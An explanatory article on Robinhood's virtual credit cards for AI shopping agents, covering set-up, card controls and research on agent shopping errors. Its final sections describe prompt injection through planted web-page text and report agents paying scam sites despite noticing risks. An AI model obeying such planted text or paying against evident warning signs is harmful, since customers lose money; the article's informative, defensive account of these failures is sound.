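# Robinhood's virtual credit cards for AI shopping agents

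## What did Robinhood launch in May 2026?

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, an American company best known for its stock-trading app, launched the Agentic Credit Card, a credit card number that a customer can assign to an AI agent so that the agent can buy things. An AI agent is software that uses a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) to carry out tasks, such as browsing a shop and paying, with little or no human input at each step. The customer tells the agent what to buy and on what conditions, and the agent pays with a different number from the one on the customer's own card. The customer sets a monthly limit or approves each purchase in an app, and can delete the agent's card at any time.

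On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) opened the agent card to people who already held its Gold Card, an ordinary credit card that pays back 3% of what the customer spends. Purchases by an agent earn the same 3%. People without a Gold Card could not get an agent card that day, because Robinhood puts Gold Card applicants on a waitlist and checks their credit. Applicants must also live in one of the 50 US states and subscribe to Robinhood Gold, a membership that costs $50 a year.

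Robinhood's announcement told existing cardholders that they could connect their AI agents that day, and its set-up instructions were already online. Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) instead said customers would "soon" be able to use agents to shop. Gold cardholders needed a desktop computer, not a phone, to connect an agent. They could then create a card for it, choose a spending limit or approvals, and have it make purchases.

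On the same day, Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, which lets a customer's AI agent buy and sell shares from a separate account that holds only the money the customer puts there. It began as a public beta and covered only shares.

### Robinhood's examples

Robinhood illustrated the card with four imaginary customers. A sneaker collector tells the agent to buy a new release in the right size once the price falls below $300. A restaurant lover wants a table at the most exclusive place in town as soon as the right date and time become available. A small business owner has the agent buy items on an order list, such as the ingredients for a custom cake for less than $50, or buy a website domain. A pet owner asks for a durable dog toy with a five-star rating on Amazon for no more than $30. The card's product page, Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, also gives the example of presale concert tickets.

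For the sneakers, the table and the tickets, the agent mostly has to keep checking, perhaps for weeks, and then act within minutes while the customer is asleep or at work. Letting the agent pay by itself is most useful for these errands, and requiring the customer to approve each purchase is the biggest nuisance. The cake and the dog toy involve little waiting but some judgment, because somebody has to decide which flour to buy and whether a toy with five stars from eleven reviewers counts as highly rated.

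The price conditions in these examples are also instructions the customer gives the agent. The card itself has only a monthly spending limit, so if the agent misreads "below $300", the card has no $300 limit to check the purchase against.

### The card and the companies behind it

Robinhood built the agent card from an existing feature, virtual cards. A virtual card is a card number with no physical card, tied to an existing credit account but different from the main card's number. If a thief gets the number, the customer can cancel it and keep the account. When Robinhood introduced the Gold Card in March 2024, it already included virtual cards for one-time purchases and for free trials that the customer wanted to end automatically (Robinhood, 2024). The agent card's charges go to the same Gold account, but the agent does not receive the number of the customer's regular Gold Card.

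The new part is that the customer's AI agent fetches the card number from Robinhood when it reaches a shop's checkout. It does this through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that Robinhood runs. MCP is an open standard that lets AI agents connect to outside services and use their functions.

From there the purchase runs much like any other online card payment. Suppose the agent has found a dog toy for $28:

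1. The agent enters the card number on the shop's payment page, in place of the cardholder.
2. The shop passes the charge to its own bank.
3. The shop's bank sends a payment message through Visa, the card network. Visa carries such messages between banks and sets the rules for disputes, but it does not lend the customer any money.
4. The message reaches the issuer, the bank that extends the credit. For the Gold Card this is Coastal Community Bank. The issuer answers yes or no, and this answer is the authorization.
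5. If the answer is yes, the shop sends the toy, its bank collects the money from the issuer through Visa, and the cardholder owes the $28.

Robinhood itself has no part in those five steps. Its subsidiary Robinhood Credit offers the Gold Card and deals with customers through the Robinhood Banking app, but it is a financial technology company, not a bank. When Claude buys the dog toy, its developer Anthropic also has no role in the authorization, and it neither lends nor receives the money.

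### Customers bring their own agent

Robinhood did not include a shopping agent with the card. Its support article, *Agentic Credit Card*, says that the company's MCP server will not browse the internet or find things to buy. The agent has to reach the checkout on its own, and the server then supplies only the card number. Robinhood wrote in the announcement that "the agent can scan for the best prices", but Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reworded this in a way that made the card seem to do the scanning.

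The support article has instructions for connecting Claude, ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). Other agents that support MCP can also connect, and Robinhood's product page lists OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users run on their own machines. Two customers with identical cards and instructions can get quite different results, because the quality of the shopping depends on the agent, which Robinhood does not make or supervise.

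Robinhood seems to have expected a technical audience, judging by the many programmers' tools on the list and by the set-up. ChatGPT users had to switch on a developer mode, and Cursor users had to paste lines into a configuration file. Robinhood advertised a "seriously quick setup", which was probably true for people already familiar with MCP configurations.

"We want to encourage early adopters of agents to bring their own tools," Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice-president of product at Robinhood, told the business magazine Fortune for its launch-day report, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026). He added that the field was still nascent and that Robinhood wanted to learn from these users. He also told the technology site TechCrunch that customers had asked to connect the models and agents they already used, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood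 is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*. Both reasons are plausible. A third, which he did not mention, is that Robinhood does not have to build a good agent, or answer for how well it shops, if customers bring their own.

### Was it one of the first?

Robinhood called the agent card "one of the first products of its kind". This modest claim holds up, though it depends a good deal on which products count as similar.

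Roberts pointed out that two payment firms, Stripe and Ramp, already offered virtual cards for agents, and that Visa and Mastercard had introduced processing and security services for such cards. He described Robinhood as the first big retail brand to offer them to its users. Stripe sells payment technology mainly to businesses, and Ramp provides company cards and expense software, so neither had offered agent cards to hundreds of thousands of individual cardholders. Semafor also named Google and Stripe as companies whose agents could already make card purchases, and used the phrase "first of its kind" only for Robinhood's trading tool.

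Google complicates Roberts's claim because it is a far bigger consumer brand than Robinhood. According to The Next Web, Google had announced a shopping cart and a payment protocol at its 2026 developer conference that let agents complete purchases across its search engine and other services. Neither is a credit card, so Roberts's claim still holds if it refers only to a big consumer brand giving its customers a credit card number for an agent to use.

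*Robinhood Gold Card's Most Underrated Feature*, Merritt's comparison for a card-review site, lists American Express, Capital One and Citi as companies that also let at least some of their cardholders create virtual cards. Their customers could presumably have pasted such a number into an agent's instructions well before May 2026. The new part of Robinhood's launch was an official way for the agent to get the number directly from the company. The agent can also look up the card's settings and past purchases, but it can't see anything else in the customer's account. In its announcement, Robinhood contrasted this direct access with the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" (unapproved ways for one program to connect to another) that people had to rely on elsewhere.

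### The Platinum Card and other changes since launch

In May, Robinhood promised that its Platinum Card would support agents when it launched later in the year. The company had announced the card, which has a $695 annual fee, in March.

Robinhood launched the Platinum Card on 22 July. It invited a first group of customers and planned to widen access over the following months (Robinhood, 2026). The announcement covered hotel credits, airport lounges and a mattress discount, but did not mention agents. But by August, Robinhood's help pages listed four types of virtual card for Platinum cardholders: free trial, single use, standard and agentic. Robinhood therefore very probably extended agentic cards to Platinum cardholders within about three months of promising to do so.

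Further down the same help page, Robinhood's instructions for creating a virtual card in the app list only the first three types. The agentic type is probably missing because it is set up elsewhere. Gold cardholders don't create an agent card from that menu either, because the set-up opens when they connect an agent to the MCP server. The omission could also mean that the agentic type was not yet working for Platinum customers, but this seems less likely.

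Few people could have used the extension at that point. The Platinum Card was still invitation-only in August, with a waitlist for everyone else. It also isn't obviously a better card for an agent than the Gold Card. It pays 5% back on eligible restaurant spending but only 1% on most other purchases, so the $30 dog toy earns 30 cents on a Platinum Card and 90 cents on a Gold one. Flights earn 5% only when the customer books them through Robinhood, so an agent that buys a cheaper seat on an airline's own site wouldn't get that rate.

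Robinhood's vaguer promise was to expand what both agent products could do "over the coming weeks and months". It made a large addition for trading on 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which research the market and trade. Customers will be able to create these agents inside the Robinhood app without connecting any outside software, and can still connect their own agents for trading. The company presented the new agents as tools for investors and did not announce any shopping features for them.

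The visible changes to the card are much smaller. A version of Robinhood's support article, *Agentic Credit Card MCP*, that was circulating by mid-June includes set-up steps for OpenClaw that were missing at launch. The product page had already listed OpenClaw as compatible, so Robinhood seems to have improved the documentation rather than added a feature. In Merritt's review, which was online in November, the agent card is still one of four types of Gold virtual card, and customers still use it with outside agents such as Claude and Codex.

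Merritt writes in the review that customers can set a limit per transaction on an agent card, but at launch in May, Robinhood offered only two settings, purchase approval and a monthly limit. Robinhood may have added the third since, or Merritt may have carried it over from the standard virtual card, which has a limit per transaction.

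## How does the agent pay, and what can the card's controls stop?

An agent pays by entering the number of its Robinhood card on a shop's payment page, much as a person would. Robinhood can withhold the number from the agent, and the card's controls can block a charge, but Robinhood can't control what the agent puts in the basket. Most conditions a customer sets, such as a maximum price or a shoe size, therefore work only if the agent follows them.

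### Connecting an agent and creating its card

The customer starts in the agent's settings rather than in Robinhood's app. In Claude's desktop program, for example, the customer adds the address of Robinhood's banking MCP server to the list of connectors. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the customer can add it with one command. The customer then signs in to Robinhood to give the agent permission. For OpenClaw, Robinhood tells customers to ask the agent for an OAuth link and open it themselves. OAuth is a standard way of giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

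During this sign-in, Robinhood opens the screens for creating the card and choosing its settings. A customer who begins on a phone has to copy the link to a desktop computer. To change the settings later, the customer uses the Robinhood Banking phone app. Switching devices is a nuisance, but an agent that can click and type on the customer's laptop normally can't reach the phone on which the customer approves purchases or raises the limit.

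According to Robinhood's support article, a connected agent can read three things:

- the agent card's number and the details that go with it
- the agent card's settings
- the agent card's past transactions

The agent can't change any of the card's controls. For instance, it can see that its monthly limit is $500 but can't raise it to $5,000. It can't see anything else in the customer's account.

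An agent often starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so it can use the transaction history to check whether it already bought something, such as a pair of shoes. But a card transaction normally records the shop and the amount, not the item, so the agent might see only that it spent $280 at a shoe shop.

These restrictions cover only what the agent gets from Robinhood. Some agents work in the customer's browser, where the customer may already be signed in to Amazon with a primary Gold Card or a debit card on file. If the agent buys something without changing the payment method, the charge goes to that card, and the agent card's limit and approval setting don't apply. Robinhood does not mention this in its support article. A careful customer would remove the saved cards first or give the agent its own shop account.

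Customers can have more than one agent card. Robinhood says on its product page that they can create a virtual card "for any AI agent" and manage all the cards in one place. According to Merritt, they can create up to five new virtual cards a day, with no cap on how many are active at once. The monthly limit applies to each card separately, so two cards with $500 limits allow $1,000 of spending a month.

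### From the instruction to the charge

Once the card exists, a purchase goes like this:

1. The customer tells the agent what to buy and on what conditions, in Claude or whichever program the agent runs in.
2. The agent searches for the item, chooses a shop, fills the basket and goes to the checkout.
3. On the payment page, the agent requests the card details from Robinhood's MCP server.
4. The server sends the details, and the agent enters them in the shop's form along with the billing and delivery addresses.
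5. The agent submits the order, and the shop sends the charge through its bank and Visa for authorization.

If the shop requires a password or blocks automated visitors at step 2, the agent has to get past that before it can use the card. The customer may also have to supply the addresses, because Robinhood does not list them as something an agent can read.

Robinhood describes no check of the basket at step 3. As far as its documents show, the agent can get the card number without reporting the shop, the item or the price, and the number is the same whatever it is buying. Some other payment systems give the agent a token that works for only one purchase.

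After step 4, the agent has the card number, which may stay in its conversation history. The shop may also keep the number on file for the next order. In the trading disclosures of its launch announcement, Robinhood warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms. The same must be true of a card number. An agent that still has the number could presumably pay again without requesting it from the server, so the checks on the charge itself matter more than the checks on the connection.

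Some of those checks apply to every purchase on the account. The customer needs enough available credit, which the agent card shares with the primary card. A charge can also be declined as suspected fraud. According to Robinhood's Gold Card FAQ, the customer can sometimes confirm such a charge in the app and then retry the purchase with the same card. Robinhood doesn't retry it automatically, so with an agent card the customer would have to see the alert, confirm the charge and get the agent to go through checkout again. Some fraud declines are final, and even Robinhood's support staff can't override them.

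The agent's spending can also affect the primary card, because Robinhood sometimes puts a hold on an account when the frequency and size of recent purchases suggest that the customer may fall behind on payments.

It is unclear whether the bank or Visa can tell that an agent made a purchase. Neither responded to questions about how they would verify agents, according to American Banker's *Robinhood's bet on agentic trading and purchasing is 'wake-up call'*. Robinhood knows which card numbers it created for agents, but a charge to one of them doesn't prove that the agent made the purchase, since a thief or the customer could have used the number.

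### Which conditions does the card enforce?

A customer might tell the agent, "Buy these shoes in size 10 when they fall below $300." The size and price limit are only instructions to the agent, like the price conditions in Robinhood's own examples. But Robinhood's side enforces the monthly limit, so a charge that would take the month's total over it should fail, however the agent interprets its instructions.

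The only other setting Robinhood listed in May is manual approval, and a customer who turns it off must set a monthly limit. A customer who keeps approval on can apparently set a limit too, but doesn't have to. Neither setting restricts the agent to a particular shop, product, quantity or date, or caps the price of a single purchase, though no purchase can exceed what remains of the month's limit.

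The customer's instruction goes to Claude or ChatGPT, so Robinhood's systems have no obvious way to compare it with the charge. If Robinhood had a copy of the instruction, it could detect that a $480 charge exceeded the customer's $300 limit, because the payment message normally includes the total and the shop's name. It still couldn't tell from that information whether the shoes were the right size.

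In its launch announcement, Robinhood promised that if a payment looks wrong, its support team "can review exactly what you asked the agent to do" and what the agent then did. But Robinhood also said in the announcement that it does not monitor or supervise the agents its trading customers connect, and it's unclear how support staff would see a cardholder's instructions. Perhaps the agent sends a description of the purchase when it requests the card number, or perhaps support staff ask the customer for the conversation. A description from the agent would be weak evidence of what the customer asked for, because an agent that misunderstood the instruction would probably repeat the mistake in its description. In either case, the review would happen after the purchase, too late to block the payment at checkout.

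A per-purchase limit would let the card enforce "below $300." Merritt mentions such a limit for agent cards, but leaves it out of her main description of them. In its August Platinum Card FAQ, Robinhood lists single-transaction limits as a feature of *standard* virtual cards and names the agentic type without describing its settings. Agent cards most likely still have only the two settings from May, but customers can check in the app.

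If so, Robinhood's older standard virtual card has better price controls than the card it made for agents. A standard card can have both a monthly limit and a limit per purchase, and it can cancel itself on a chosen date. A customer could paste a standard card's number into an agent's instructions to get an enforced price cap. But the agent could then not look up the card's settings and past purchases, and the customer would lose manual approval, which Robinhood doesn't list for standard cards.

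A customer can also set a rough price cap by using one agent card for one errand and setting its monthly limit just above the target price, with room for tax. With sales tax of 8%, shoes at $299 cost $322.92, so a $300 limit would block the purchase. A $325 limit would allow it and still stop a mistaken $480 purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying two unwanted pairs at $150 each before tax.

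### How does manual approval work?

When manual approval is on, Robinhood notifies the customer before the agent buys something, and the customer accepts or refuses the purchase in the Banking app. It is unclear whether approval is on by default. Robinhood told customers to "opt in" to approvals in its announcement, but wrote of "choosing to turn that off" in its support article. Either way, customers choose during set-up and can change the setting later in the app.

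Robinhood has not explained when a purchase is held for approval, which affects how much protection approval gives. If the MCP server withholds the card number until the customer approves, an agent that kept the number from an earlier purchase could skip the request. If the check happens at authorization instead, it could cover every charge to the card, including one by a thief. However, a shop normally expects an answer from the bank within seconds, so the first attempt might fail and the agent might have to try again once the customer has approved. Robinhood's promise that customers can approve every purchase "before it goes through" fits a check at authorization better but doesn't confirm it.

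Launch-day press reports also differed on whether customers could set a threshold for approvals. The Next Web reported that they could require approval for every transaction or only for those above a certain amount. Roberts instead described optional notifications when the agent spent more than a given amount, and a notification by itself doesn't stop a purchase.

Other reporters mentioned no threshold. Mehta (2026) wrote in TechCrunch's *Robinhood now lets your AI agents trade stocks* that customers could choose whether the agent should seek approval "every time it makes a payment". Axios and Quartz (2026) also described a choice about approving each purchase.

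Robinhood's own documents are the better evidence, and they match the reports from Mehta, Axios and Quartz. The support article lists the settings customers will find, and it includes no dollar threshold for approvals or alerts. The error may have come from a briefing before the launch. Roberts and Mehta both published at 8:30 a.m. New York time, so Robinhood had probably given reporters the details in advance. Someone may have described a planned feature, or a reporter may have misunderstood the monthly limit.

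A price threshold for approvals would have been useful, because a customer who wants to check expensive purchases has to approve the cheap ones too. With a $100 threshold, the agent could buy a $28 dog toy on its own and still ask about anything over $100.

### A $500 limit and a pair of shoes

For example, a customer might want one pair of shoes in size 10 for less than $300 and give the agent a card with a $500 monthly limit. The table compares that card with one that has manual approval and no limit. It ignores tax. Every row except the one about a second pair assumes no earlier spending that month.

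| What the agent tries to buy | $500 limit, no approval | Manual approval, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| The right shoes for $280 | Goes through | Goes through if the customer accepts in time |
| The right shoes for $480 | Goes through | The customer can refuse |
| The wrong size for $280 | Goes through | The customer can refuse, but may not notice |
| A second $280 pair in the same month | Fails, because the total would be $560 | The customer can refuse |
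| The right shoes for $280 in a sale at 3 a.m. | Goes through | The customer is probably asleep |

The $480 purchase is at least $180 more than the customer allowed. The agent might have read the price of a different model or followed a false instruction on the shop's page. Either way, the card treats the charge like any other purchase within the $500 monthly limit. The agent has only $20 left to spend that month, which limits further losses but also stops it from buying a $28 dog toy that the customer may well want.

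Robinhood does not say when the monthly limit resets. If it resets on a fixed date, such as the first of the month, an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 late on 31 August and another $500 just after midnight. Two of the mistaken $480 purchases could then go through, for a total of $960. If Robinhood instead counts the previous 30 days at every purchase, the agent could never spend more than $500 in any 30-day period. Until Robinhood publishes the rule, a cautious customer would assume that an agent could spend twice the limit in one night.

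Manual approval would stop the $480 mistake if the customer checks the amount. It is less reliable for catching the wrong size. Robinhood doesn't describe what appears in the approval request. If it contains only the shop and the total, the customer will see a reasonable $280 charge and would have to open the agent's conversation or the shop's basket to find the error.

Requiring approval is a particular problem in the 3 a.m. sale because the customer is asleep. The agent finds the shoes at $280 and requests approval, but the size sells out before the customer wakes at seven. Robinhood does not say how long an approval request stays open. Even a request that lasted all night wouldn't help much, because the shop doesn't have to hold the shoes. Delay is a bigger problem with concert tickets, since ticket sites often release unpaid seats within minutes.

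Customers can change the settings from day to day. Someone expecting a sneaker release could keep approval on during the week, then turn it off on the night of the sale and set a limit of $325. The agent could then buy the sneakers while the customer slept, with less money at risk than under a $500 limit. This takes planning, so it wouldn't help with unexpected sales.

### What happens when the customer deletes the card?

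If the agent buys the $480 shoes overnight, the customer can delete the card with one tap in the morning. This should stop further purchases with that number, but it doesn't undo the shoe purchase.

Robinhood has not published separate rules for deleted agent cards, but its FAQs for the Gold Card and the Platinum Card explain what happens to cancelled virtual cards in general. The Gold Card FAQ predates the agent card, while the Platinum Card FAQ lists agentic cards as a type of virtual card. Both give the same rules for pending charges and refunds, so these very probably apply to agent cards too.

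A charge is pending when the bank has authorized it but the shop has not yet collected the money. Only the shop can cancel a pending charge, so the customer's best option is to contact the shop before it ships the order. Deleting the card can wait a few minutes if the agent has no other purchases to make.

If the shop agrees to a refund, the money goes to the Gold account even if the customer has deleted the card. The customer therefore doesn't need to keep a risky card open while waiting for the refund, which can take up to 15 days to appear. Robinhood doesn't say whether a refund also restores the month's spending limit. If it doesn't, a customer who keeps the card and returns the $480 shoes would have to raise the limit before the agent could buy the right pair.

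Deletion can also interrupt a purchase that the customer wants. Merritt warns that single-use cards work badly with shops that charge separately for each parcel in an order, because the card cancels itself after the first charge. A customer who deletes an agent card between charges for an order of cake ingredients could likewise receive the flour but not the chocolate.

Deleting a virtual card should block the next payment for a subscription, but it does not end the contract, and the merchant may still ask for the money. Merritt notes that the customer still has to cancel with the merchant, which is more accurate than Robinhood's suggestion in the Gold Card FAQ that cancelling a card used for one subscription "will effectively allow you to cancel the subscription".

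Automatic renewals could cause problems with one of Robinhood's examples, buying a website domain. Companies that sell domains often renew them each year with the card on file. If the customer deletes the agent card before then, the renewal could fail and the customer could lose the domain. Otherwise, the seller will charge the card a year later without any action by the agent. Robinhood doesn't say whether manual approval applies to automatic renewals.

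Deleting a virtual card also does not erase the card details that the shop or the agent has stored. The number should stop working for new charges. However, Visa and other card networks run services that can give shops a customer's new card details when a bank replaces a card, so that subscriptions continue. Robinhood does not say whether its agent cards are included. A deleted virtual card has no obvious replacement, so a shop probably could not use these services to charge another of the customer's cards, but it is still worth checking later statements for the subscription.

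Disconnecting the agent from Robinhood's MCP server gives less protection than deleting the card. It stops the agent from fetching the card number again, but the agent may still have the number in its history, and a shop may have it on file. Those copies should stop working only when the card is deleted.

Locking the primary card may not help either. Robinhood's *Get started* guide says that a lock blocks future purchases on the card, but doesn't say whether it also covers virtual cards. Robinhood's instructions for Platinum Card disputes suggest that it might not, because when a customer disputes a charge on the primary card, Robinhood locks only that card and the virtual cards keep working. A customer worried about an agent should therefore use the agent card's own controls. To pause the agent without deleting its card, the customer can turn on manual approval and refuse any requests.

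## How often do shopping agents make mistakes or get tricked?

Shopping agents follow simple, explicit orders well, but they often fail when the customer leaves something unsaid or when the shop tries to influence them. An agent can misread the instruction and buy shoes in the wrong size. It can also understand the instruction but choose badly, for example by paying $295 for shoes that cost $260 on the next page. Other people can also trick it with a fake shop or instructions hidden in a web page.

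Researchers have measured all of these failures in simulated shops. The experiments did not involve Robinhood's card, but the agents that customers connect to it run on the same model families, such as Claude and GPT. The models change quickly, so results from 2025 are mostly of historical interest.

### Misreading the instruction

By 2025, agents reliably followed simple instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) showed agents eight products and specified a budget, a color or a brand. The newest models tested almost never made a mistake.

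Agents make more mistakes when shoppers leave requirements unstated. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 tasks built from real Amazon products and reviews, with about ten requirements in each. The shopper's request included only some of them, so the agent had to find the rest by reading the shopper's profile or asking the right question, and then recommend one product. Of the seven models tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 57.1% of tasks, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, was right in 19.5%.

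In this test, missing one requirement out of ten normally fails the whole task. GPT-5.4 met 81.0% of the requirements but got only 47.0% of the tasks right. It met 88.1% of the requirements stated in the request, and about 70% of those it had to find in the profile or learn by asking a question. Almost every model read the profile, so the agents mostly had that information but failed to use it.

Agents also make more mistakes when requests are vague. Average accuracy was 51.8% when the request implied at most one requirement without stating it, and 27.2% when it implied three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect, so a customer has little to lose by writing a long instruction. "Black running shoes, men's US size 10, new, under $300 with tax and delivery" is safer than "my usual running shoes, under $300". The first instruction should include these details, because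 a customer who is asleep during a 3 a.m. sale can't answer the agent's questions.

In Robinhood's example of shopping for a durable, five-star dog toy, the agent can read the star rating off the page but has to judge durability from the reviews. Du and colleagues found that agents did worst on requirements that had to be judged from reviews, meeting between 33.7% and 67.4% of them depending on the model. When agents failed, it was usually because they had not found a review that showed whether the product met the requirement.

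Agents also guess at product features. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyzes 69 failed runs by GPT-5, a model from 2025. In 27 of them, the agent claimed that a product had some feature, such as being "pet-safe", without confirming it in the product's details. It had usually inferred the feature from the product's title.

A shopping agent could find the right product but still get the order wrong, for example by choosing the wrong shoe size. In *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal AI assistants, the strongest models did well on shopping overall but noticeably worse on sizes and quantities, vouchers, and keeping track of the balance.

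Even the order of the words in a request can change what the agent buys. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best on two measures, such as a laptop with a low weight and a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. In 45 of 50 runs, the agent bought the product that was best on the first measure among those it had looked at. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the one that was best on the other measure, now listed first, in 41 of 50 runs. The agent explained that the customer wanted to prioritize the first measure, though the customer had never said so.

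### Choosing badly among products

In 2025 tests by Allouah and colleagues, most of them at Columbia and Yale, shopping agents' choices depended heavily on where a product sat on the page. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four, with positions, prices, ratings and badges varied at random. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that sold 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner sold about five times as often in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's share of purchases from 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%, depending on the model. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

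*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which customers' agents dealt with agents representing restaurants and contractors. Every model accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, so the speed of an offer mattered more than its quality. An agent booking a table this way would usually choose the first restaurant that answered.

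Newer agents can usually find the best product in a neutral shop, but many fail to when the shop promotes other products. Li and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built nine simulated marketplaces and ran agents from five model families through 52 tasks, three times each. Each task had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the customer's requirements.

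Each marketplace in the study had two versions with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, rankings that buried some products, and costs that appeared late. Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral runs and 17.3% of the runs with sales techniques.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary shopping. The researchers used all eight techniques at once and never to promote the best product, whereas real shops sometimes promote a bargain. But single techniques also lowered success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a low level of reasoning, found the best product every time in a neutral general store. Sponsored slots alone cut its success rate to 63.3%, biased rankings to 75.0% and late costs to 83.3%.

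In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents bought it in 48 of 60 runs, up from 0 of 60 when it was in its normal place. In 45 of the runs with the product in its normal place, agents had looked at it without buying it, so the slot did more than make them notice it.

This is probably consistent with Allouah and colleagues' finding that a "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's sales when position on the page was held constant. A sponsored slot also moves the product up the page, which apparently outweighs the effect of the label.

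In the general store with all eight techniques, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it found the best product from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, never found it at low effort. The reasoning setting in ChatGPT could therefore change the price a Robinhood customer pays.

But high effort was not enough in a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90.0% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page, so it did little of the kind of price scanning that Robinhood advertised.

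In those 50 runs, the agent still bought something that met the customer's firm requirements. A Robinhood customer would similarly get shoes in the right size for less than $300, even though a cheaper pair was available. The loss is modest, but the customer may never notice it. The monthly limit can't prevent it, and manual approval helps only if the customer has also looked for a cheaper pair.

When some costs appear late, an agent can end up comparing the wrong prices. In one test, search results showed the price of a product's basic version, and the price of the version the customer needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs.

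Li and colleagues also tried to fix this with software that made the agent pin down the customer's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. In the 88-page store, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80.0%. A customer could ask for the same steps in the instruction, but that may not work as well as the software.

### Fake shops and padded totals

Some shops deceive customers. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added several deceptions to a simulated shop and gave agents 45 shopping tasks. In one version, the shop overcharged by 20% at checkout. In another, it added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart.

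The researchers first warned the agents in general terms that websites might not be trustworthy. All five models then accepted the padded total and the extra item in every run that got that far. Next, the researchers told the agents to check the cart and the total before paying, and to stop if anything was wrong. Depending on the model, 11% to 27% of runs still ended with the extra item, and 75% to 100% ended with the padded total.

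A 20% markup would raise the price of a $280 pair of shoes to $336. That breaks the customer's $300 condition but fits within a $500 monthly limit, so the card would allow it. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may check totals more carefully, but the late-cost test with GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that confusion over the final price persists.

Deceptive designs apparently fool people less often than they fool agents. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites an experiment by Cuvin and colleagues in which such designs fooled agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time.

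A fake shop can take the whole payment. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2026 in which the top sponsored result on Google led to a fake Aldi store selling a television on wheels, which the real Aldi doesn't stock. An agent searching for such a television would have seen the same advertisement.

The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary requests. On 53 legitimate sites, the agents completed nearly all their tasks. The six models fell for the scams in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 18%. On sites that took money for goods that would never arrive, the rates ranged from 16% to 49%.

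These models are recent, but most are small, fast versions, and the largest models may do better. The agents also began each run on the scam site, so an 11% rate doesn't mean 11% of shopping trips end in fraud. The test was too easy in one respect, because the researchers made sure every scam site showed a warning sign before payment, while an actual scam shop may look normal until the parcel fails to arrive.

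In 45% of the successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before paying. When the researchers only asked whether a site was a scam, agents identified 97% of the scam sites. Agents that voiced a concern but paid anyway mostly cited the customer's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. A customer who writes "spend up to $300" on shoes may only mean to limit the price of the shoes, without agreeing to extra fees.

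Wu and colleagues also tested adding one sentence to the request to warn the agent that some websites might be scams and tell it to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut the rate of successful scams by 24 percentage points. It also lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points, which seems a good trade for most customers.

Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. Their caution about sharing card details may not protect Robinhood's customers. In several of the payment scams, the agent paid by bank transfer or from a balance already saved on the site. With Robinhood's card, the agent has to type in the card number to pay, so a fake shop that gets a payment also gets the number. It's unclear whether an agent would treat a fake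 checkout page as an ordinary purchase or as a request for card details.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

Prompt injection targets the AI agent, whereas a scam site tries to fool anyone who visits. An attacker plants text in a web page, a review or an email, and the agent follows it as if it were a real instruction. The agent might then buy a different product or send information to a stranger. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described prompt injection in 2025 as "far from a solved problem".

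Some older models were easy targets. In the Magentic Marketplace simulation, planted instructions often diverted all of the payments made by agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. Since then, the AI companies' own tests have shown large improvements:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Browser use, no extra safeguards | 8.0% |
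| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Browser use, with Anthropic's safeguards | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | General test by Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI's automated attacks, various settings | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacks, various settings | 0.21% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, and those for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety report released with a new model). Gray Swan is a security firm. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks 99.79% of the time, which means attacks succeeded 0.21% of the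 time.

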